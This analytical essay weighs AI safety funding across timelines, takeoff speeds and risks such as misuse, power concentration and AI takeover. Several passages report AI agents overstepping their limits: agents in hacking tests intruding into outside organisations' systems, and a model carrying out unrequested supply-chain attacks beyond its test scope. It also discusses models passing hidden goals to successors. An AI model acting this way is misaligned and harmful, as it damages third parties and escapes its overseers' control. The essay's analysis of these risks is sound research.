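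Several commenters on the post saw problems with this. A laboratory's leaders would have to think an unfinished theory deserved their AI researchers' time. People would also have to trust AI to continue the work, which is risky if the research is meant to make AI trustworthy. One commenter guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, even with help from AI. If that guess is roughly right, the prospect of such help probably doesn't justify a slow project that has little value otherwise.

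### Turning leverage into numbers

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), by a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, tries to work out how much weight each period deserves. The calculation starts from when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the world, which may be years before or after AI reaches any particular milestone. Some of those decisions have probably already been made. Others, such as how to use very powerful AI once it is safe, could come long after AI has taken over AI research.

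This shifts attention towards later years. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by about September 2028. Yet in a discussion with tlevin, he endorsed assigning only about 15% of the importance of all these decisions to the years before 2029. He assigned 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to the years after 2036.

The next step is to multiply each share by the leverage of work in that scenario. The calculation uses a leverage of 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036, and 1/3 for the years after 2036. The products are 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13. Dividing each by their total, 1.03, turns them back into percentages. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a smaller difference in leverage, chosen only for illustration.

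| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage in the original | Weight | Leverage in the milder version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 2/3 | 28% |

In the original version, the years before 2029 get more than three times the weight of the years after 2036. In the milder version, they get slightly less weight than the later years. A funder who divided $100 million according to these weights would spend $44 million on the period before 2029 under the original version and $24 million under the milder one.

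We have no good way to tell which version is more accurate. The original multipliers are crudely adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and tlevin says of them, "Quite possibly these are totally wrong." Small changes in the multipliers can also change the ranking of the periods. If the latest period's leverage is always the reciprocal of the earliest period's, the years before 2029 get the most weight once their leverage passes about 1.7. The claim that the calculation favours the earliest period therefore depends on distinguishing a leverage of about 1.5 from one of about 2, which no available evidence allows us to do.

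The weights in the middle of the table change much less. The years from 2029 to 2036 get 44% of the weight in the original and 48% in the milder version, and they would get 45% if leverage were the same in every period. A funder who accepts Greenblatt's view of when the important decisions will come can therefore be fairly confident in work that produces results in three to ten years, such as training researchers or setting up a new institute.

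The weights are a better guide for one person than for a whole field, because the threefold leverage would shrink as more people prepared for early arrival. tlevin also thinks the field's current division of effort may be close to what the calculation recommends, so there may be little reason to shift more people to preparing for early arrival.

The original applies the weights to a student considering a master's degree in public policy. She would study in 2027 and 2028, and the degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. In the simplest calculation, her work in each period affects only that period's decisions. If leverage is the same throughout, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so she should take it. With the original weights, the scores are about 87 for work and 61 for the degree. With the milder weights, they are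 72 and 67.

She should therefore start work under either set of weights, although the funder's budget differs greatly between them. The degree stops being worthwhile once the years before 2029 have more than 1.2 times the leverage of the following eight. But the calculation also assumes that she would be as useful in her first job as at the same salary grade years later. A junior employee may influence hardly any important decisions before 2029, in which case the degree could still be the better choice.

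### What the future is worth at each date

Preventing a takeover does more good if the future humans go on to have is better. Most arguments about leverage leave this out, but MacAskill and Taylor consider it in a note for Forethought. They asked how good the future would be, assuming no takeover, if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a future close to the best possible. To get there, humanity has to pass four tests, and the value of the future is the product of the chances of passing each. Each chance in the table assumes humanity has passed the tests above it.

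| Test | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never gain control of nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people avoid fixing on bad ideas or failing to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
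| Relative value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

In the top row, Taylor estimates that if automation comes in 2027, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, and that there is a 22% chance that a small group then seizes power there. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and, if it gains one, a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. Together these make about a 24% chance of failing the test. If automation comes in 2035 instead, she lowers the chance of a coup in the United States to 10%, because takeoff would probably be slower and institutions better prepared. But China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%, which cancels most of the improvement.

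Taylor's figures imply that the future is worth 1.29 times as much (0.27 ÷ 0.21) if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. MacAskill's imply that it is worth 1.54 times as much (0.068 ÷ 0.044). Work that could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good in the 2027 scenario only if it reduced the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. If 2035 were twice as likely, the thresholds would be about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

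These ratios reduce the advantage of early arrival but do not necessarily remove it. If the threefold leverage in *Timelines to what?* reflects only how neglected and tractable the early scenario is, adjusting for the value of the future lowers it to about twofold. The same adjustment would almost eliminate a 1.5-fold advantage.

Both rated the 2045 scenario below the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. Taylor reports 0.14 for 2045, although her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16. Correcting this narrows 2035's lead but doesn't change the order.

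MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different people. They suggest that researchers and policy specialists who know the field well and can start immediately focus on early scenarios. Such people are scarce, and they may be able to reduce takeover risk by enough to outweigh the lower value of the future in those scenarios. By late 2026, the end of 2027 was little more than a year away, so this advice was of little use to anyone who still needed training.

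They think funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Money is harder to spend well in a hurry, and a slower takeoff might give funders a long period to pay for automated researchers that people knew how to control. Once one AI system could do a job well, a funder could pay for thousands of copies without recruiting or training anybody.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people plan for 2045 if they want to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as protecting democracy or helping societies form accurate beliefs. They think takeover is less likely if automation comes late, and better institutions do little good if AI takes control. If humans have a 70% chance of keeping control in an early scenario and a 90% chance in a late one, the same improvement to institutions is worth 29% more in the late scenario.

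This advice supports critics who want more work on structural risks, because a field that plans mainly for the next few years will tend to neglect work whose benefits come in the 2040s. But it doesn't fit every structural risk. Taylor estimates the chance of a coup, if the United States dominates, at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. Someone who works on preventing AI-enabled coups may therefore have more risk to remove, and less time to do it, if automation comes early.

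MacAskill and Taylor describe several of their probabilities as "illegible guesses". They first expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, but changed their minds after considering how much influence China might gain. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. They think the numbers matter less than the principle that anyone comparing arrival dates should consider what humans would do with the future if they kept control of it.

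## Testing the claim that automated research multiplies other risks

A funder who gives no extra weight to early arrival might still put automated research first if it makes the other dangers worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists dangers that could follow if AI-driven research sharply accelerated progress: capabilities could advance faster than society can keep up, humanity could lose control of AI, and the checks on power within and between states and companies could erode severely. On this view, automated research makes misuse, concentration of power and takeover all more likely.

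If automated research multiplies other risks, safety money spent on it also helps protect people from those risks. That could be a strong answer to the charge that this spending crowded out work on them. But the answer works only if automated research does raise the other risks, and if a safety dollar spent on it reduces them by more than a dollar spent on them directly.

### Four dangers of faster research

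In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Ord named four ways AI that improves AI could be dangerous, one of which is that safety work falls behind. He expects AI to speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment or governance, so people would reach each level of capability less prepared than they otherwise would. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that capabilities could outpace deliberation inside the company that builds them. Falling behind in these ways would increase the risk of misuse as well as takeover. If five years of progress happened in one, and a law on DNA screening took a year to pass, models would by then be five years more advanced than those its drafters had in mind.

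A misaligned model could also build its own goals into its successor, which could pass them on again. This mainly adds to the risk of takeover, but a person inside the company could exploit the same process by planting hidden instructions in a model that designs other models.

Ord also worries that faster progress would deprive society of warnings. Early cars were slow and few, so people learned about road deaths before millions of fast cars were in use. If five years of AI progress happened in one, the model released in 2027 would be the one otherwise due in 2032. People might never see an intermediate model cause damage on a manageable scale, and so might not learn from it what to regulate.

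The last danger he describes is that the leader's advantage grows. A laboratory one year behind the leader today is only somewhat less capable. If the leader then makes five years of progress in a year, the same laboratory is about five years behind at today's pace. That encourages companies to race and concentrates power in whichever one automates research first.

However, a large lead might make misuse less likely. If one company is far ahead, few organisations have a model that could help design a new weapon, and that company's safeguards cover most of the danger. A slower takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, including those that let anyone download their models. So a fast takeoff may not raise every risk.

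Ord takes the figure of five years in one from a rule of thumb of Tom Davidson's, and calls it guesswork. He also suggests that each danger could need its own remedy. For example, inspecting every new model for hidden goals would help against a corrupted line of successors, but would not help a company that had fallen five years behind.

### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress, in AI and other fields, in less than ten years. The resulting challenges would include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, automated armies that never disobey, and a contest for resources in space.

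MacAskill and Moorhouse convey the pace by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They quote Robert Kennedy's later judgement that the American side would have taken a far riskier course with only a day to decide.

They expect such an acceleration to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. But a higher risk per year doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk overall. Suppose ten new technologies each bring a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 10% whether they arrive over a century or within a decade, although the yearly risk is about ten times higher if they arrive within a decade. The total rises only if faster arrival makes each technology more dangerous.

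MacAskill and Moorhouse have a good reason to think automated research would multiply other risks. Technology would speed up, but human thought, elections and treaty negotiations mostly wouldn't. They compare this to living through the last hundred years of invention with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some effects of faster progress would reduce risk. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and AI could make societies richer before the worst dangers arrive. Risks that accumulate over time, such as natural pandemics, would have fewer years in which to occur. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress would bring distinctive challenges that people should prepare for, not that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They give reasons to expect several risks to rise but don't estimate by how much.

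### Automated research on defences

Automated researchers could also work on protecting against risks. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe AI systems that would do alignment research, strengthen computer security, screen for dangerous pathogens and spot outbreaks early enough to contain them. Other tools could help rival countries find agreements that suit both, and check that each keeps its promises without the checks exposing its secrets.

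How much automated research multiplies other risks depends heavily on the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose a system that designs viruses appears three months before one that detects them. If progress is five times faster than today and the gap is still three months, defenders are exposed to as much progress on the attacking side as would take fifteen months at today's pace. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommend preparing data, tests and users for defensive tools now, so that people can adopt the tools as soon as AI is capable enough.

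Companies will decide how much of their AI labour goes to defence. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and gains AI systems equal to another 50,000 researchers. If it assigns 1% of that AI labour to safety, its safety effort grows sixfold, but its effort on everything else grows 56-fold. The companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security when the danger is greatest. But according to the introduction to Wiblin's interview with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, none has committed to a particular fraction.

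Defensive tools can also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help extortionists make credible threats. Any new application might also attract investment that speeds up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) addresses this worry by noting that some applications, such as negotiation tools, seem peripheral to core AI progress.

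How much automated research multiplies misuse therefore depends partly on what laboratories and governments choose to do. If laboratories put enough of the automated labour into defences and governments adopt the results quickly, a fast takeoff could leave people better protected against some attacks than a slow one would.

### From multiplication to priority

Suppose that automated research does raise other risks. It still doesn't follow that funders should pay for work on it first.

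Suppose a misuse catastrophe can happen only if takeoff is fast. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 30%, and the catastrophe has a probability of 6% given a fast takeoff, the overall risk is 30% × 6%, or 1.8%. Halving either probability reduces the risk to 0.9%. So when a risk is the product of two factors, multiplication alone gives no reason to work on one factor over the other.

Misuse can also cause a catastrophe in a slow takeoff, which changes the comparison. If a slow takeoff carries a 2% risk of one, the overall risk is (30% × 6%) + (70% × 2%), or 3.2%. All these numbers are invented to show the method.

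| Measure | Risk of a misuse catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | None |
| Halve the chance of a fast takeoff, to 15% | 2.6% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Halve the misuse risk in both scenarios | 1.6% | 1.6 percentage points |

Working directly on misuse prevents more than twice as much harm as slowing takeoff. Slowing takeoff only lowers the risk from 6% to 2%, while direct work reduces the risk whether takeoff is fast or slow. A bigger multiplier doesn't reverse this. If a misuse catastrophe had a 20% probability in a fast takeoff, halving the chance of a fast takeoff would lower the overall risk by 2.7 percentage points, and halving the misuse risk would lower it by 3.7.

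Halving the chance of a fast takeoff does more good than halving one risk directly only if it lowers several risks. Suppose that takeover and a seizure of power by a small group follow the same pattern as misuse, each with a probability of 6% in a fast takeoff and 2% in a slow one. If the three risks simply add up, halving the chance of a fast takeoff lowers each by 0.6 percentage points, or 1.8 in total, compared with 1.6 from halving any one of them. With only two such risks, the total reduction would be 1.2 points, less than from halving one of them directly.

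Adding the risks double-counts futures in which two catastrophes happen. If the three harms are independent within each scenario, the upstream measure cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points and halving the risk of one harm cuts it by about 1.5, so the ranking doesn't change. Simple addition would be more misleading if takeover were very likely, since a takeover might leave little for a later misuse catastrophe to destroy.

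The result also depends on how much more likely each harm is in a fast takeoff. Let n be the number of equally likely harms, p the chance of a fast takeoff, and k the number of times more likely each harm is if takeoff is fast. Halving p prevents more harm than halving one of the risks if:

(n − 1) × p × (k − 1) > 1

With three harms and a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, the upstream measure saves more than the downstream measure only if k exceeds about 2.7. The example used a k of 3. If k were 2, meaning each harm was twice as likely in a fast takeoff, the upstream measure would save 0.9 points and the downstream measure 1.3. The defensible range for the chance of a fast takeoff beginning before 2031 was 4% to 36%. At 36%, k has to exceed about 2.4, and at 4% it has to exceed 13.5. Nobody has measured k for any of these harms.

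The result can also reverse if one harm is less likely in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose a large lead for one company made a misuse catastrophe less likely, so that its probability was 1% in a fast takeoff and 2% in a slow one. Slowing takeoff would then add 0.15 percentage points of misuse risk. The upstream measure would reduce the combined risk of the three harms by about 1.05 points, which is less than the reduction from halving takeover risk alone.

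In all these comparisons, each halving costs the same. In the example with three harms, the upstream measure loses its advantage per dollar if it costs about 13% more than halving the misuse risk, and it could easily cost far more. A government can make its own DNA suppliers screen their orders, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say that rules requiring safety tests before release would probably need international agreement, or they would favour countries that ignored them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also say that one group can often speed up a helpful application alone, while delaying a dangerous one may take a consensus.

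### Slowing the research or aligning the researchers

The argument about many harms applies to measures that slow or govern automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that policymakers find out how far laboratories have automated their research and develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. It also recommends helping society adapt, which is downstream work that would also be useful in a slow takeoff.

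Governing automated research can involve trade-offs between risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could build a large lead and use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. That would increase the concentration of power that Ord fears, unless the leader credibly promised to share power and benefits. They also suggest speeding up work on algorithms now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research and progress peaks at a slower pace. A funder who cared only about the length of takeoff might support this, but it would leave less time to negotiate treaties or train officials.

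Limits can target particular capabilities. In a working note on international AI projects, Forethought distinguishes capabilities that pose major risks, such as giving instructions for making bioweapons, from those that help people manage risks, such as forecasting. A rule that restricted only the dangerous capabilities could reduce misuse without delaying defences. It would also cover less than a general slowdown, so the arithmetic for three harms wouldn't fully apply to it.

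In this calculation, aligning automated researchers counts as work on a single harm, takeover, even though its subject is automated research. If the work succeeds, an automated researcher won't sabotage its successor's training. But the researcher may still build a model that is excellent at designing viruses if the company asks for one, and a criminal may still steal that model. In the example with three harms, alignment work that halved the risk of takeover would save 1.6 points and leave the other two risks unchanged.

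Alignment could even increase the other risks. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI loyal to a dictator's commands would remove that check. A company that trusted its automated researchers would also have less reason to slow them down.

How aligning AI affects the risks of misuse and power grabs depends on what developers align it with. If a model's written rules require it to refuse to help with weapons or coups, getting it to follow those rules reduces several risks at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to settle hard cases in advance, such as what a model required to obey both the American Constitution and the president should do when the president gives an order that may violate the Constitution.

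Many defenders of alignment work would say that this understates its value. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, making the other problems irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand will achieve little once AI can do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably come late.

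But they think other problems would arise before AI could solve them. People who wanted to seize power could do so with AI of intermediate ability, and would then control whatever came next. They think a human seizure of power would probably be possible earlier than an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to take control with help from people who already had power.

Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, also have to come early. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

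Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and *AI Tools for Existential Security* in March 2025, so the case that automated research called for much more than alignment was available before most of the large grants of 2025 and 2026 were made. Dickens judged that technical safety research received much more money than policy work. If the same is true of spending on automated research, the argument that automated research multiplies other risks best supports the policy work, which gets less of the money. The argument also gives funders who accept it a reason to move money from technical work to governance, provided they can find governance projects that work.

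### Incidents that fit several categories

The sums above count takeover and misuse as separate harms, but events in 2026 were harder to classify as one or the other. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems. Several of the intrusions happened during tests of the agents' hacking abilities.

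For the affected organisations, these were cyberattacks, the kind of harm that work on misuse aims to prevent. But no criminal had ordered them, and OpenAI said that in one case its models had taken actions it did not intend, which makes that case look like misalignment. The incidents also had a structural side, because some of the tests should have stayed isolated from the internet, and outside organisations bore the consequences when the isolation failed. Australia's prime minister also complained that OpenAI had been too slow to disclose an intrusion there.

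Industry critics blamed many of the incidents on the companies' poor security. If they are right, isolating the tests better would have prevented much of the harm, whatever the agents' goals were, and would also make the systems harder for outsiders to misuse.

The incidents are only weak evidence that automated research multiplies other risks, because the companies were mostly testing cyber skills and the agents weren't redesigning themselves. But the incidents do show how the risks could become connected. A laboratory that automated its research would run many capable agents with access to code and computers, so similar incidents would have more chances to occur.

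Amodei made that connection in September 2026. As IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports, he warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also warned that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. This is one executive's forecast, but the event he describes would be a cyber catastrophe caused by a loss of control. Counting it under both headings would exaggerate the benefit of an upstream measure.

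The intrusions were also the kind of warning that Ord fears we would not get in a fast takeoff. The agents did limited damage, and the companies had time to review their tests. OpenAI delayed a new model in September partly because the model had behaved in unauthorised ways. If AI had been improving five times as fast, it would have made fifteen months' worth of progress during a three-month investigation of one failure, before anyone had applied the lessons.

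## Counting the cost of neglected misuse and structural risks if takeoff is slow

A slow takeoff would give people more warnings like the intrusions of 2026, and more time to act on them. It would also lengthen the period in which AI can help someone do serious harm but hasn't yet transformed the defences against it. If the field has spent too little on misuse and structural risks, that mistake would do the most harm in a slow takeoff.

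### Risk that builds up each year

Some dangers grow with time and others don't. *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the EA Forum, traces the distinction to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. Unless someone learns to deflect asteroids, for example, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. (Bostrom called this a step risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the other name to Toby Ord.)

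Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over the months. Surgery brings a much higher risk of dying on the operating table, but the patient faces it only once.

Takeover is mostly a transition risk, because the danger is greatest around the time AI first becomes able to overpower people. Misuse is closer to a state risk. In every year that AI can help with a weapon and defences can't reliably stop it, somebody new may try. If h is the chance of a misuse catastrophe in any one year, and T is the number of years, then:

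chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of a catastrophe were an illustrative 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 1.5% over three years and about 9.5% over twenty. The twenty-year figure is slightly below 10% (20 × 0.5%) because adding up the yearly chances counts futures with more than one catastrophe more than once.

The yearly risk would probably change over twenty years as attackers and defenders got better tools. The numbers in this table are invented to show how much such changes matter.

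| Yearly risk | Over 3 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Starts at 0.5% and halves every five years | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Starts at 0.5% and doubles every five years | 1.5% | 32% |

Forethought's note comparing early and late arrival of superintelligence gives reasons why the years before it arrives could be unusually dangerous. AI could make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has used it to prevent them, and great powers may be especially likely to fight while the race between them is undecided. But the spread of AI could also strengthen biological defences and improve government decisions, and the note tentatively concludes that the benefits of wider use will outweigh the dangers.

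The formula overestimates the harm from a slow takeoff if most of the danger from a new capability comes in the months before defenders adapt to it. Misuse would then resemble the earlier example of ten technologies that each bring a 1% risk no matter how quickly they arrive, and extra years with the same technologies would add little risk.

A slow takeoff can be safer overall even though it means more years of exposure to misuse. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of avoiding a misuse catastrophe is 98.5% over a three-year takeoff and 90.5% over a twenty-year one. If the fast takeoff also carried a 20% transition risk, the slow one would be safer as long as the extra preparation brought its transition risk below about 13%. In a model by Binder that Bostrom cites, waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of surviving the transition rises proportionally by more than the yearly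 background risk. With an 80% chance of survival and a background risk of 0.5%, another year would have to raise that chance by about 0.4 percentage points.

A funder can't choose the length of takeoff, but she can estimate how much good her money would do in each case. Suppose a programme lowers the yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. It would lower the total risk by about 0.3 percentage points over a three-year takeoff and about 1.8 over a twenty-year one, so it would do about six times as much good in the longer takeoff.

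A very small risk may still be small after a sixfold increase. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. If the yearly risk were 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the chance of catastrophe over twenty years would be only 0.2%. The case for spending on misuse therefore depends on how much AI helps attackers.

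### Evidence on misuse

The best direct test in biology found that AI helped novices much less than experts had predicted. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work through tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received technical instruction, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

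Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A gap that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). AI seemed more useful for parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

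The researchers combined all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

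The trial could have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project.

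These results are a good reason to doubt the largest claims about how much AI helped novices in 2025. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that AI would raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. But we can infer little from the trial about trained biologists, who can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, or about the stronger models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

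The evidence on hacking is more worrying. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because nobody had asked for the attack and it struck targets outside the scope of the test, the result is evidence of misalignment as well as hacking skill. It doesn't measure how much the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests, would help a criminal.

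The companies' declarations offer another kind of evidence. Leading developers define levels of dangerous capability in advance and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. They acted first on biology. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against help with biological and similar weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology that July. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest. As of early October, no leading developer appeared to have declared that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

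That order fits the view that AI became dangerous as a tool for attackers before it could automate a laboratory's research. It supports building defences against misuse now, whatever one believes about takeoff. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and a low threshold for biology and a high one for AI research would produce the same order even if a model's abilities in both had grown at the same pace.

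Some of the declarations were also precautions. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the stronger protections, but it had not established that it was. Reaching one threshold also doesn't mean reaching the next. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The order of the declarations can't show which danger would do more harm or how long the gap before automated research will last.

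### Which neglect can be repaired

Neglect is repairable if later spending can still achieve most of what earlier spending would have. Suppose underfunding delays the programme that lowers the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.4% by five years. Over a twenty-year takeoff, the delay adds about 0.46 percentage points to the total risk, a quarter of the reduction the programme could have achieved. The field can still secure the other three quarters if it funds the programme properly after the delay.

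Waiting for a warning before building a defence adds more risk the longer the defence takes to build. Suppose the risk from misuse is negligible until an attack in 2032 shows that it has risen to 1% a year, and that a defence could halve it. Starting work only after the attack, instead of having the defence ready, adds half a percentage point of risk if the work takes one year and nearly four points if it takes eight.

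Most kinds of protection have some parts that money can buy quickly and others that it can't. The division in this table is a judgement, and the boundaries would differ between countries.

| Area | Possible within about a year | Likely to take several years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | Buying masks; screening DNA orders at willing suppliers | New vaccine factories; clean air systems in public buildings |
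| Old software | AI-assisted searches for flaws; rewards for people who report them | Replacing hospital and power-grid equipment that can't take updates |
| Legislation | Drafting bills and testing them with experts | Passing, enforcing and defending a law in court |
| Trained institutions | Hiring outside advisers | Officials with technical knowledge and the trust of other agencies |
| Labour-market policy | Larger payments through an existing benefit system | New retraining systems; taxes that rely less on wages |

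A field that misjudged takeoff could catch up on the items in the left-hand column. For example, a funder who kept money in reserve could buy a mask stockpile soon after a warning, unless every government was trying to buy one in the same month. Work on the items in the right-hand column needs to start earlier, for the same reason as the twelve-year treaty and the student's career discussed above.

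In software, the benefit of finding flaws quickly depends on the slower work of fixing them. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools were already finding flaws on a scale no human could match before language models arrived. Defenders benefited, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. But a hospital that learns of a flaw in an old scanner still has to fix it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the hospital may need to raise the money for a new one, and patients remain exposed until it does.

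Countries can legislate quickly after a disaster, but they may legislate badly. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The narrower version that eventually passed required the offender to have knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later be forced into restrictions on AI that are more burdensome and less effective. Neglecting misuse and structural risks could therefore lead to both a catastrophe and a poor response to it.

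Labour-market policy looks easier to postpone. The same essay accepts that AI's effects on employment have so far been slow, with American unemployment below 5%. If job losses build up over a decade, governments will have warning. But national averages can hide losses in particular occupations. Transformer notes that AI has already upended the job market for translators. A retraining scheme that opens in 2032 will do little for translators who lost work in 2026.

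Neglecting a risk can cause permanent harm even if the neglect is later corrected. A country can build better defences after a pandemic, but it can't bring back the people who died. Similarly, if a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, improving its release policy afterwards won't recall the copies. The risk of permanent harm strengthens the case for early work, even work that can be done quickly, because there may be no second chance to prevent the harm.

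A shortage of funding for work on preventing AI takeover would also be easier to fix if takeoff is slow, because researchers would have years to observe automated researchers and improve methods of controlling them, perhaps with the systems' help. A fast takeoff might leave no time to make up for a shortage of alignment research, so defenders of the field's focus can reasonably say they risked the mistake that was easier to correct. This argument justifies their spending on takeover better than it justifies any failure to start the slow work on misuse and structural risks, some of which would have cost little to begin.

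### Who else would act

People outside the AI safety field would have more time to respond in a slow takeoff. Forethought expects governments, philanthropists and other institutions to become aware of the danger and spend more on it, and more effectively. Its argument is about takeover, but it applies at least as well to misuse, which banks and governments already have reasons to prevent.

Spending by others could cancel the advantage that longer exposure gives to work on misuse. In the example above, a programme did six times as much good in a twenty-year takeoff as in a three-year one. If returns are logarithmic and others spend six times as much in the slow takeoff, an extra dollar does about the same good in both. Growth of that size is plausible, since Hewlett and OpenAI made their 2026 commitments within a few months of each other, before any AI-assisted attack had killed thousands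 of people.

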